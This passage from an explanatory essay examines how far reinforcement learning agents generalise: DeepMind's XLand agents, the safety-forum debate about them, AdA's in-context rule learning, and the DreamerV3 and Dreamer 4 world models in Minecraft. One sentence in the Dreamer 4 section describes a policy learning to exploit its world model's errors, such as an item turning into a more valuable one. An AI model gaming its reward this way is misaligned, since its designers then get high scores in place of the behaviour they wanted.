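Some hand-written tasks used kinds of worlds that the training generator never produced. In one, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although every training world had a way up. The agent searched for one and then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

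It is hard to say how much the agent understood here. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp, or just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. DeepMind said that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occurred consistently. But the agent reliably noticed when an accident had helped. In another task, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes away from each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, looked over each arrangement, and stopped when it reached the right one.

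Several of the hand-written tasks defeated it completely:

- With a chasm between the agent and its target, it walked in and stayed there. No training world had contained a place without an exit.
- When it needed several ramps to climb several floors, it failed, though it could sometimes improvise one.
- In a task where another player followed it everywhere, it had to get that player onto a particular floor. It only had to walk there itself, but it never tried.

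The third failure affects how to read the main test result. The impossible tasks that the researchers set aside mostly involved controlling another player. When such a task became possible because the other player was willing to follow, the agent still scored nothing. The agent did score wherever a human could in the generated test set, but that set contained almost no solvable goals of this kind.

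### Thirty minutes of further training

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each. This took about half an hour and gave the agent one two-thousandth of the experience it had in its last generation. They compared the fine-tuned agent with the same agent before fine-tuning and with a new network trained on the task for 100 million steps.

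| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| New network, 100 million steps | 9% |
| Trained agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Trained agent, fine-tuned for 100 million steps | 77% |

An agent could score 900 only if the goal were true from the first step, which is usually impossible because the agent has to walk somewhere first. The percentages are therefore minimums for the share of the achievable score that each agent earned, and a fine-tuned agent at 77% may be quite close to the best achievable score. Most of the new networks earned nothing. The fine-tuned agent learned to lead the player that was following it to the right floor.

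Something from the earlier training clearly carried over, but these figures don't show what, because the new network had to learn to see, walk and pick things up as well as play the game. An agent trained on a single XLand game would have been a more informative comparison. If that agent had adapted just as quickly, the benefit would have come from basic skills and not from training on so many goals.

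### Reading the agent's internal state

To find out what the network represented, the researchers recorded 30,000 episodes and sorted the internal states into clusters, using a method that needs no labels and places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. They then checked whether a state's cluster alone could show if a given property was true, such as the agent holding an object.

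A property counted as present if the classifier's balanced accuracy was at least 80%. Balanced accuracy averages how often the classifier is right when the property is true and how often it is right when the property is false. If only 5% of states were rewarding, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

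The agent's memory recorded whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding something. The output of the goal-attention module also showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although the policy never receives the reward. To represent this, the network has to recognise from the images that the objects are in the relation its current goal specifies. "My goal is satisfied" applies to every goal, so it is the study's best candidate for a concept in the sense used here. This internal signal probably also explains why the agent stopped moving the cubes when it did. But nobody altered the signal to see whether the agent would then stop too early or carry on too long, so its effect on the agent's actions is only a reasonable guess. The finding is also less surprising because the classifier had been trained to recognise the predicates that define the reward.

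The researchers did not find one of the properties they looked for. They could tell that the agent had correctly recognised the predicates in the option that was earning it reward, but they could not read out the truth of all the predicates in its goal, including those in options it was not pursuing, from any of the three parts of the network they examined. They conclude that the agent has a good but narrow picture of the world, focused on what it is doing. This negative result is weaker than the positive ones, because clusters capture only the larger differences between states, and a probe trained for the purpose might have found more. Part of the explanation may also be that the agent does not see all the relevant objects at once, since an agent walking toward a pyramid is not looking at the sphere behind it.

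If the finding is right, the agent reuses its ability to recognise predicates but does not keep a running record of which ones are true. It uses the same memory and classifier for every goal, and the goal input determines which predicates they check. When the goal changes, the agent has to look again. This would help explain why an agent with 450 steps of memory did no better than one whose memory had just been wiped.

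### Mostly new combinations

Nearly all the held-out goals were new combinations of predicates. Training could draw on all 212 of them, so the tests contained no relation, colour or shape that had been missing from the training goals. Because recoloured copies were banned, the logical structure of the game also had to be new, which makes these combinations more demanding than the fetching robot's blue mug. The researchers did not try the harder test of leaving an object such as a purple pyramid out of every training goal and then asking for one.

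The slab would have made a good test of an unused distinction. Agents saw slabs throughout training, and one agent climbed a slab to reach its target, but no goal had required agents to tell a slab from a cube. Giving them the goal "hold the slab" would show whether they could connect an object they had seen and handled to their goal input, and how many steps of fine-tuning this took. Size is a similar case, but the network may have discarded information about it, in which case "hold the largest sphere" would test a discarded distinction. Other players' goals are unobservable, although an agent can sometimes guess them from behaviour.

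The chasm and missing-ramp tasks are different because they set an ordinary goal in a new setting. The task with the player who follows the agent is harder to classify. Its goal used a familiar predicate, but success depended on how another player reacts to the agent, which had apparently never mattered much before. The agent could solve the task after half an hour of fine-tuning, so its sensors must have been good enough. Only a probe before fine-tuning could have shown whether its network already represented the other player's reactions or had to learn them.

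### The argument over how general this was

The study prompted a long discussion on AI safety forums. In *DeepMind*, a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo called the result a somewhat big deal. He compared the agents to GPT-1, a modest language model that preceded much more capable ones, and expected bigger networks and longer training to improve agents as they had improved language models. *What I Read* (2021) quotes another commentator, 1a3orn, who thought the level of generality was "entirely unprecedented" for a reinforcement learning agent.

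1a3orn also felt that training the agents' memory to predict the predicates was like cheating, and that it would be impossible with a much richer goal language. The agents' skill at switching between options seemed less impressive to 1a3orn because the network had a built-in slot for each option. One reader replied that the format is more flexible than it seems, because a goal like "(A or B) and (C or D)" can always be rewritten as "(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or ...". The two goals are logically equivalent, but the second has four options, and the games in the study had at most three. 1a3orn accepted the equivalence but said the real objection was to building the grammar into the network.

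Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own opinion, was more sceptical in *Alignment Newsletter #159* (2021). His rule of thumb was that a network generalises along a dimension, such as the colour of a target, if its training varied along that dimension, and otherwise does not. XLand varied the goals and the layout of the worlds, so agents could handle new goals and new layouts. He predicted that they would fail in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand, and on any goal outside the predicate language, such as "move all the pyramids near each other". He rejected the idea that they had learned general strategies for solving problems.

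The goal language can express his example in the test worlds. Each of those worlds contained exactly three pyramids, one of each colour, so "all the pyramids near each other" is a single option with three "near" predicates, which the agents could have received. The goal becomes inexpressible only when the number of pyramids can vary, because the agents had no way to represent "all". The rest of his argument fits the failures well, since the agents walked into the chasm after training that never varied whether a fall was reversible.

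The sharpest disagreement was about physics. A critic on Kokotajlo's thread pointed out that gravity, collisions and the gadgets worked the same way in every XLand task, so the agents could generalize only to new geometry and new goals expressed in a simple logic. Kokotajlo answered that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws, and nobody considers them less general for it. The critic replied that the work was interesting as a test of whether agents could do new tasks without enormous amounts of training data, so people should count only what was new in the test, not what had been repeated billions of times in training.

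This seems the right way to count, and by that count the study showed that agents can pursue a very large number of new combinations of human-chosen predicates. It could not show whether they would learn a rule that nobody had given them. DeepMind studied that question in its next version of XLand.

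## Can an agent learn a new rule without further training?

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that could work out new rules within minutes while its network weights stayed fixed. In its environment, XLand 2.0, some pairs of objects turned into a third object when they came together, and AdA often had to find out for itself which pairs would.

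### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose the fetching robot's mug cupboard opens only while the drawer beneath it is shut, and nobody has told the robot. Its makers could fine-tune it on this cupboard. Each attempt would adjust the weights slightly, and after enough attempts the robot would shut the drawer first and still do so a month later. Or the robot could tug at the door, shut the drawer, tug again, and rely on its memory of those attempts. This would take far fewer attempts, but the robot would lose the rule as soon as someone cleared its memory.

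The second kind of learning is known as in-context reinforcement learning. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses it as a policy with an extra input:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t, C_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current situation, and the context $C_t$ lists every earlier situation in the task, with the action the agent took and the reward it received in each. The weights $\theta$ no longer change, but the context grows with every step, so the network can act differently the second time it faces the same cupboard.

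Memory alone is not enough for an agent to learn a new rule without further training. The first XLand agents had memory, but spending 450 steps in a world gave them no visible advantage. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore looks for "in-context improvement", which means better performance as information about the task accumulates. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when an agent improves this way with frozen weights, the only plausible explanation seems to be that the network carries out some form of reinforcement learning each time it computes an action.

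### Rules that the agent has to discover

XLand 2.0 keeps the goals and worlds of the first version and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "yellow sphere near black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in the condition disappear and the new ones appear. The agent always knows its goal, but a task may hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it.

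To make a task, a generator picks a goal and a chain of rules that leads to it. It then adds irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, which can use up objects the agent needs, so triggering every possible rule is a bad strategy.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, except for the direction AdA faces, and AdA tries again. Its memory carries over between trials and starts empty on each new task. Unlike the first XLand agents, AdA also receives its latest reward as an input.

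In a hand-written test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys objects the agent needs to make it. Say the world holds a yellow sphere, a purple pyramid and a black pyramid, and each trial lasts 300 steps. A run might go like this:

| Trial | What the agent does | Result | Steps rewarded | What it should remember |
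|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the sphere to the black pyramid | Both vanish, and it can no longer make a cube | 0 | This pair is a dead end |
| 2 | Carries the sphere to the purple pyramid | A black cube appears, and the agent holds it from step 200 | 100 | This pair makes the cube |
| 3 | Does the same by a shorter route | It holds the cube from step 120 | 180 | The shorter route |

With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and found either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it repeated the solution more efficiently, and by the eighth trial it scored almost as well as a fine-tuned version.

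In another test task, holding the correct one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Without memory of earlier trials, it has a one-in-three chance of success on every trial. If it remembers them, it can repeat a success or rule out a failure, so its chance rises to $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ on the second trial and 1 on the third.

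### How AdA learned to experiment

During training, AdA played up to six trials of each task, and the training algorithm credited its actions with rewards from later trials as well as the current one. An experiment that earned nothing in the first trial could therefore still be reinforced if it led to reward in the third. Over billions of steps, this favoured policies that experiment and use the results.

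The network needed a suitable memory for this. AdA used a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to compare the present moment with stored past moments and draw on the relevant ones. Its memory covered about 1,800 steps, or six of the longest trials. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention to it closed most of the gap in performance with the transformer.

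The choice of tasks also mattered, as it had in the first XLand. AdA's curriculum kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's value estimates were least accurate in the last trial, a sign that the agent still had something to learn even after a chance to explore. This curriculum worked better than an updated version of the earlier task filter, and both worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

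Like the later generations of agents in the first XLand, AdA began by partly imitating an already trained agent, in this case a smaller one. Without this technique, called distillation, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million, but with it the larger one did clearly better.

AdA did not plan its experiments around the time available, although Bauer and colleagues describe its exploration as "hypothesis-driven". It received the number of remaining trials as an input, so with eight trials it could have given up some reward in the first to learn more. But its first-trial scores were the same whether it had one trial or eight. Giving up early reward may not be the best policy in XLand, or training may have discouraged it by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

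### Improvement over trials

AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 generated test tasks, with the largest gain going from one trial to two. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. A version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 trials, continued to improve for more than half an hour.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also tested whether AdA could learn new tasks in as few attempts as people. It compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, after each person had practised on 23 others. The median scores of both rose at a similar rate. The comparison is approximate, because the players reported lag and AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, though the people also had a lifetime of experience with objects.

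Larger networks, longer memories and more varied tasks all helped. The researchers varied the transformer's size from 6 to 265 million parameters, its memory from 600 to 4,200 steps, and the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion. Size and memory made the most difference when AdA had many trials, so they seem to have improved its learning within an episode more than its first attempts. However, when all sizes were given the same amount of computation, a mid-sized transformer with 57 million parameters did best. The benefit of size also depended on how varied the tasks were. When every task took place in a single empty room, performance began to fall above 42 million parameters. On varied terrain, it rose up to 75 million, the largest size in that comparison.

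AdA could also learn from a demonstration in which a fine-tuned agent controlled its body for the first trial. If the solution used one or two rules, AdA often triggered the right one immediately afterwards. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring.

AdA failed some tasks even after a human demonstration. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but either one is destroyed if the agent holds or touches it, so the agent has to push them with a third object. In Transform to Transport, it has to turn an object into something it can carry safely, then turn it back. The fine-tuned version also failed at both, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be too different from the training tasks. However, the rules in Spacer Tool use familiar relations. The unfamiliar part was using one object to move another, so the failure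 is weak evidence about AdA's ability to infer a new kind of rule.

### Tests outside DeepMind

XLand 2.0 is not open to other researchers, so they cannot check these results directly. Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, offer a 3D replacement called OpenXLand, with six million terrains and six million sets of rules. In one test, AdA had to push objects instead of lifting them. Brennan, Williams and colleagues see some promise there of learning beyond the training tasks, but say that how far AdA generalises needs more study.

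*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moved the same idea to a flat grid, which runs at millions of steps per second. Researchers still use this environment, for example in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its standard setting hides both the goal and the rules, so the agent has to infer the goal from its rewards. In one experiment, Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training and tested the agent only on those, with 25 trials per task. A large gap remained between training and test performance, even on the simplest set of tasks, which had no production rules to discover.

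This is one of the closest tests of whether an agent can learn a rule whose form was absent from training, because a new type of goal has a new kind of condition for reward. However, the agent used a recurrent network without attention, the kind that had failed to adapt in DeepMind's comparison, so a transformer might have done better.

Transformers have had trouble with these grids too. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) recorded the complete learning histories of agents on 28,876 grid tasks. In a method called algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to predict the next action in such histories, and so to imitate how the agents improved. Transformers trained with this method or another common one still struggled with novel and diverse tasks. In-context learning can require a lot of varied training even when the rule is simple. In an earlier result cited in the paper,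 an agent that had to find two target squares on a 9-by-9 grid began to adapt to new combinations only after training on about 2,000 others.

More recent agents have had mixed results on new tasks:

- In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), an agent played Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid, on larger maps than in training. It had limited success but improved with experience. The maps were new, but the form of the game was not.
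- *Vintix* (2025) tested an agent on entirely new robot tasks and found it "not yet capable" of handling significantly new ones. On two of its better tasks, it reached 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inward.
- *METTA* (2026) reports more success on held-out families of robot tasks, with success rates up to about 40 percentage points above those of competing methods. Its internal representations placed the test tasks near related training tasks, so it may have recognised what each new task had in common with familiar ones.

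These agents are hard to compare directly because, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, work in this field uses different benchmarks and measures.

### Is the agent learning a rule or choosing one?

When AdA inferred hidden rules, it seems to have been choosing among forms of rule it had learned in training more than acquiring a new concept. Every rule, in training and in the tests, had a condition with a single relation, followed by a list of new objects. AdA's input had a slot for each of these parts, with a marker in place of any part that was hidden, so in a new task it only had to work out what belonged in the hidden slots. For example, if five objects are in view and the relation is "near", there are only ten pairs to try.

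An ideal agent of this kind would weigh each possible rule $r$ by how common it was in training and how well it fits the agent's experience $D$ so far:

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r).$$

If the agent gives a form of rule no chance at all to begin with, $p(r)=0$, and no amount of experience can raise it.

Trained networks do not follow this formula exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a method that in theory should act on samples from $p(r \mid D)$. They used simple problems where an agent chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An agent that followed the theory would choose the same way if it saw the same results in a different order. The trained networks consistently violated a condition of this kind, even when their overall performance was close to that of a true Bayesian method. A real network might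 therefore learn a rule that the ideal agent would exclude, but its departures from the formula could just as well be mistakes.

Training can also cover a much wider range of rules. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, an agent trained in worlds with randomised transitions and rewards. Such an agent can assume less about what a rule looks like, but it presumably needs more experience in each world, because seeing what one action does gives it little information about what the other actions do.

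A concept, as defined here, also has to serve more than one goal. AdA's goal stayed the same throughout the trials of a task, so the tests could not show whether it would use a discovered rule for another goal. AdA had probably acquired some concepts during training, such as "near", and used its memory to work out how they applied in the current world.

### An experiment that would separate the two

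*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines a task as out of distribution if it had zero probability in training. AdA's test tasks meet that definition because the researchers excluded those exact games from training. A better experiment would exclude a whole form of rule.

For example, researchers could train an agent only on rules with a single condition, then test it on a rule with two: the sphere and the purple pyramid make a black cube only if they are close together and the yellow pyramid is out of the sphere's sight. OpenXLand allows joined conditions like this, and both parts would be familiar to the agent. Suppose the objects move between trials, and the yellow pyramid starts in sight half the time. An agent that can consider only single conditions may keep bringing the sphere to the purple pyramid, and will succeed in about half its trials,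 however many it gets. An agent that learns the joint rule will start blocking the sphere's view of the yellow pyramid before bringing the other two objects together, and its success rate will approach 100%. A harder version could make the result depend on which object the agent moved first, which no single condition about the present moment can express.

The objects must move, or the agent could succeed by repeating a lucky sequence of actions. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, shows that this risk is real. After watching a video demonstration, weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time in the same situation but only 46.2% in a new instance of the task. The experiment would also need a second agent whose training included joined conditions, to show that the task can be learned from the same observations.

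If the first agent learned the joint rule, the researchers could change its goal from holding the black cube to placing it beside the yellow pyramid, without clearing the agent's memory. If the agent then made the cube without repeating its experiments, it would have used the new rule for a second goal.

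## What does an agent that learned to mine diamonds know that another goal could use?

AdA and the first XLand agents learned from rewards for the kinds of goal they would later face. An agent can also learn about its world by predicting what it will see next, which is useful whatever its goal is. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent built on this idea. Nature published a later version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in April 2025. DreamerV3 is best known for finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It has no goal input, so nobody can ask it for anything else, but most of the training that shapes its internal state isn't directly related to diamonds.

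### How DreamerV3 learns to predict

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a policy and a value function, and it trains all three while it plays. At each time step $t$, the world model does four things:

1. A recurrent network updates its memory, $h_t$, using its previous memory, the previous latent state and the agent's last action. (A latent state is a compressed code for what the agent observes.)
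2. From $h_t$ alone, a predictor guesses the new latent state.
3. The agent receives its new observation, $x_t$, and an encoder uses it together with $h_t$ to compute the actual latent state, $z_t$.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, other networks reconstruct the observation and predict the reward, $r_t$, and whether the episode continues, $c_t$.

To simulate a future, the model skips the third step and uses its own prediction as the latent state. It can then run for many time steps without input from the game.

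Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over latent states after it sees the observation, and $p$ in the second line is the predictor's distribution before the observation. KL measures how far apart the two are, and sg means that a quantity is treated as fixed during training. So $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ improves the predictor's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ makes the latent state easier to predict.

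| Part of the loss | What it encourages the internal state to keep |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing $x_t$ | Whatever the agent observes, especially things that fill much of the image |
| Predicting $r_t$ | Whatever the current reward depends on |
| Predicting $c_t$ | Signs that the episode is about to end, such as very low health |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ | Memories that help to predict what comes next |
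| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ | Predictable features, at the expense of unpredictable ones |

Of these, only the reward term depends directly on the goal. The last term can discard details that a later goal might need, and Hafner and colleagues explain that its strength is hard to set. Complex 3D scenes contain many details that don't matter for control, which calls for a strong push toward simplicity, but in some games a few pixels are crucial. The researchers gave this term a small weight and ignored any mismatch below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the latent state can take in a little surprising information at every step without a penalty.

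The policy and value function learn entirely from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience and runs for about 15 steps, which is less than a second of Minecraft. The value function estimates the rewards after the sequence ends. When the agent plays the real game, it takes the actions its policy outputs, without using the world model to look ahead.

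### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

Each Minecraft episode took place in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, use that to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe that can break diamond ore. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

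In each episode, DreamerV3 earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items on this route. The items were a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, pickaxes of wood, stone and iron, and the diamond. Its reward also fell by 0.01 for every heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for every heart it recovered. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image, a count of every item it held and readings of its health and hunger. It could craft an item with a single command instead of moving a mouse through the game's menus.

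The researchers trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. This took nine days per agent on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that a team of language-model agents has finished the whole game.

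The agent learned the route to diamonds largely from the milestone rewards, and it is hard to see how it could have managed without them. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so at the start of an episode the reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away is multiplied by $0.997^{24000} \approx 5\times10^{-32}$. The researchers claim that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula", not that it worked out the chain of items from a reward for diamonds alone.

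The milestones also left the agent much to learn. For instance, an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but only the first ingot earns a reward. Agents trained with three other algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, had the same milestones but never found a diamond. They averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points per episode, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3.

The milestone rewards make the diamond result less informative about new goals. They depended on distinguishing iron from stone, so we would expect the agent to do so. It would be more interesting to know what the agent had learned about sheep or sand, which never earned it any reward.

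### Taking the reward out of representation learning

An experiment by Hafner and colleagues on 14 tasks from several kinds of environment partly answers this question. They trained one version of DreamerV3 in which errors in predicting reward and value could no longer adjust the internal state. The reward predictor still learned, but from an internal state shaped only by the other parts of the loss. In another version, they instead stopped the signal from reconstructing observations from adjusting the internal state. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal, whereas many earlier algorithms had relied only on reward and value.

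In the first version, the reward predictor works much like a probe, since it reads the internal state without shaping it. The agent can do well only if that state already contains the information the reward depends on. The state might therefore also contain what a second reward depends on, even if no earlier goal had used it. In Minecraft, for example, the agent observes counts of over 400 kinds of item, and the world model has to reconstruct all of them. Training therefore pushes it to represent how much wool the agent is carrying, although wool is not one of the 12 milestones. A new goal of collecting wool would then depend at least partly on information that no earlier goal had used, though the agent would still have to learn how to get the wool.

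However, the reward also influences the internal state by determining what the agent experiences. A policy that earns points for iron spends its time in caves and forests, so its world model may learn very little about the ocean, even if the reward signal is blocked inside the network. Reconstruction also gives little weight to small objects. A distant sheep might cover 4 of an image's 4,096 pixels, or about 0.1%, so the model can omit it with almost no penalty. A later goal that involves finding sheep might then depend on information the model has discarded.

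The experiment showed that the internal state can be useful without being shaped by reward. This is encouraging for new goals, but each task's reward stayed the same throughout, so the agents were never tested on a second goal. As a next step, the researchers suggested training the world model on data without rewards first.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned only from recordings. This approach would suit a robot that might break things while it is still learning. The recordings contain 2,541 hours of Minecraft play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses, which OpenAI had paid people to produce for an earlier project. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 saw only the screen, at a much higher resolution, and had to use the game's menus.

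Training had three phases. In the first, one network learned to compress the video and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Neither received a task or a reward. The compression network also had to fill in randomly hidden parts of the image, up to 90% of it.

In the second phase, the researchers added an input for the current task and trained the network to predict what a human player would do and when the task would earn a reward. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a furnace and using a stone pickaxe. The task input received information from the rest of the network, but the part that predicts the video received none from the task input, so its predictions could depend on a task only through the actions taken. This was meant to stop the model from learning, for example, that diamonds appear because somebody wants them.

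In the third phase, the agent practised on experience simulated by its world model. Reinforcement learning updated only the policy and value function, while the world model stayed fixed. Updating the whole network helped only slightly more.

The final test comprised 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game. This table shows how often four agents obtained some of the items:

| Item | Imitation, new network | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
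|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The first three agents imitated human players and differed mainly in their networks' starting points. Starting from the world model rather than a new network raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%. It also worked better than starting from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text trained with far more data and computation. Predicting video had evidently helped the network learn things useful for playing. But part of the gain may have come from extra video, since the world model had learned from all the recordings and the new network only from those that showed one of the tasks. Practice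 in imagination then improved success most on the hardest items and made the agent faster.

Dreamer 4 received even more explicit guidance on the steps to diamonds than DreamerV3 had. During the test, it received a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. The agent had to carry out each instruction from raw images, but people had worked out the order.

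### Learning what the buttons do

Most video on the internet has no record of anyone's actions. To find out how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the players' actions for only some of it. They checked how well each version predicted what would happen after a given series of actions. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

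| Video with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

So 100 hours, or 4% of the total, was enough for most of the benefit. In another experiment, the model received actions only for video of the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. It also received video, without actions, of players in the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and in the End, a region of yellow blocks and black towers. When tested with actions in those two places, the model scored 76% on the first measure and 80% on the second.

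This is good evidence of reuse, because the model had never learned what key presses do in the Nether but could apply what it knew from the Overworld. It still had to see the Nether first, since a model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions there. But these scores only measure the accuracy of predicted video. The agent that found diamonds learned from recordings that included all the actions, so we don't know how well it would have played if only 100 hours had included them.

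### What the model can simulate and what the policy can do

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model. The person saw only the frames the model generated, and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall of planks three blocks wide and three high, digging a pit, and placing and riding a boat. The person completed 14 of the tasks, compared with 5 in the best of the earlier Minecraft models. After the player had placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to generate large structures the player hadn't built.

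Boats and walls do not appear among Dreamer 4's 20 tasks, so its policy had never practised those goals. The world model could still show the results when a person chose the goals and the actions.

Dreamer 4's policy could not have taken the person's place. Its task input has one setting for each of the 20 tasks, and none of them means "build a wall". The researchers say that a text description could easily replace these settings. Someone could then ask for a wall, but the policy would still have no experience of what that request requires. DreamerV3 is even more limited because it has no task input. A theorem shows that agents able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their world, but these two systems show that an agent can have a rich model without being able to pursue many goals.

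The world model has gaps too. Its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes blurs the items in the player's inventory or changes them into something else. If a player walks past a house and turns back a minute later, the model no longer has any information about what that house looked like. An agent with the goal of returning there would fail even with a perfect policy, unless it had some other form of memory.

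### Giving an old world model a new reward

In principle, an agent like Dreamer 4 could learn a new goal without practicing in the real game. Suppose its makers want it to shear sheep. They would mark the moments in the recordings when a player shears a sheep, and train a small network to predict this new reward from the world model's internal state. They would then freeze the world model, train a new policy and value function on imagined sequences, and test the result in the real game. This would take far less work than learning Minecraft again, provided that the model represents sheep and correctly predicts what shears do to them.

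Dreamer 4's own training partly tests this procedure, because the world model learned to predict before any of the 20 task rewards arrived. In the last phase, the agent improved at these tasks while the world model stayed frozen, and its success rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%. The test is only partial because the tasks had already helped to shape the network in the second phase, when its training combined video prediction with predicting actions and rewards for the same 20 tasks. People had also completed all 20 tasks in the recordings.

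Besides showing the network what success looks like, those demonstrations help stop the policy from learning to exploit the model's mistakes in imagination, such as an inventory item that turns into a more valuable one. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for straying too far from one that imitates human players. If nobody has recorded people pursuing a goal, there is no such policy for that goal. Imitating what people did for other goals might prevent some of this exploitation, but it could also discourage the behaviour that the new goal needs. DreamerV3 has no such penalty, but it keeps playing the real game, which exposes its model's mistakes.

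The choice of recordings matters for a similar reason. The researchers trained the policy and reward predictor mainly on examples of success, but they trained video prediction on an ordinary sample of play so that the predictions wouldn't become too optimistic. A model trained only on recordings of people finding diamonds might predict diamonds behind every rock, and a policy trained inside it would learn very little about how to look for them.

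A stricter test would leave the new task out of all three phases and then train a policy for it with the world model frozen. The researchers could do this twice, once with recordings that show the task and once with recordings that don't. If the agent succeeded only with the first set, the model probably stored what people did with sheep and shears in the recordings. Success with the second set would mean that the model could predict the effect of shearing from what it had learned about other tools and animals.

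### Pictures as goals

The alternative to retraining the policy for each reward is to train it for many goals in advance. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a robotics company's attempt to do this. The company's largest model, Pan, has 4 billion parameters and takes a video frame as its goal. Given a picture of a finished wall, it tries to reach a situation that looks like the picture.

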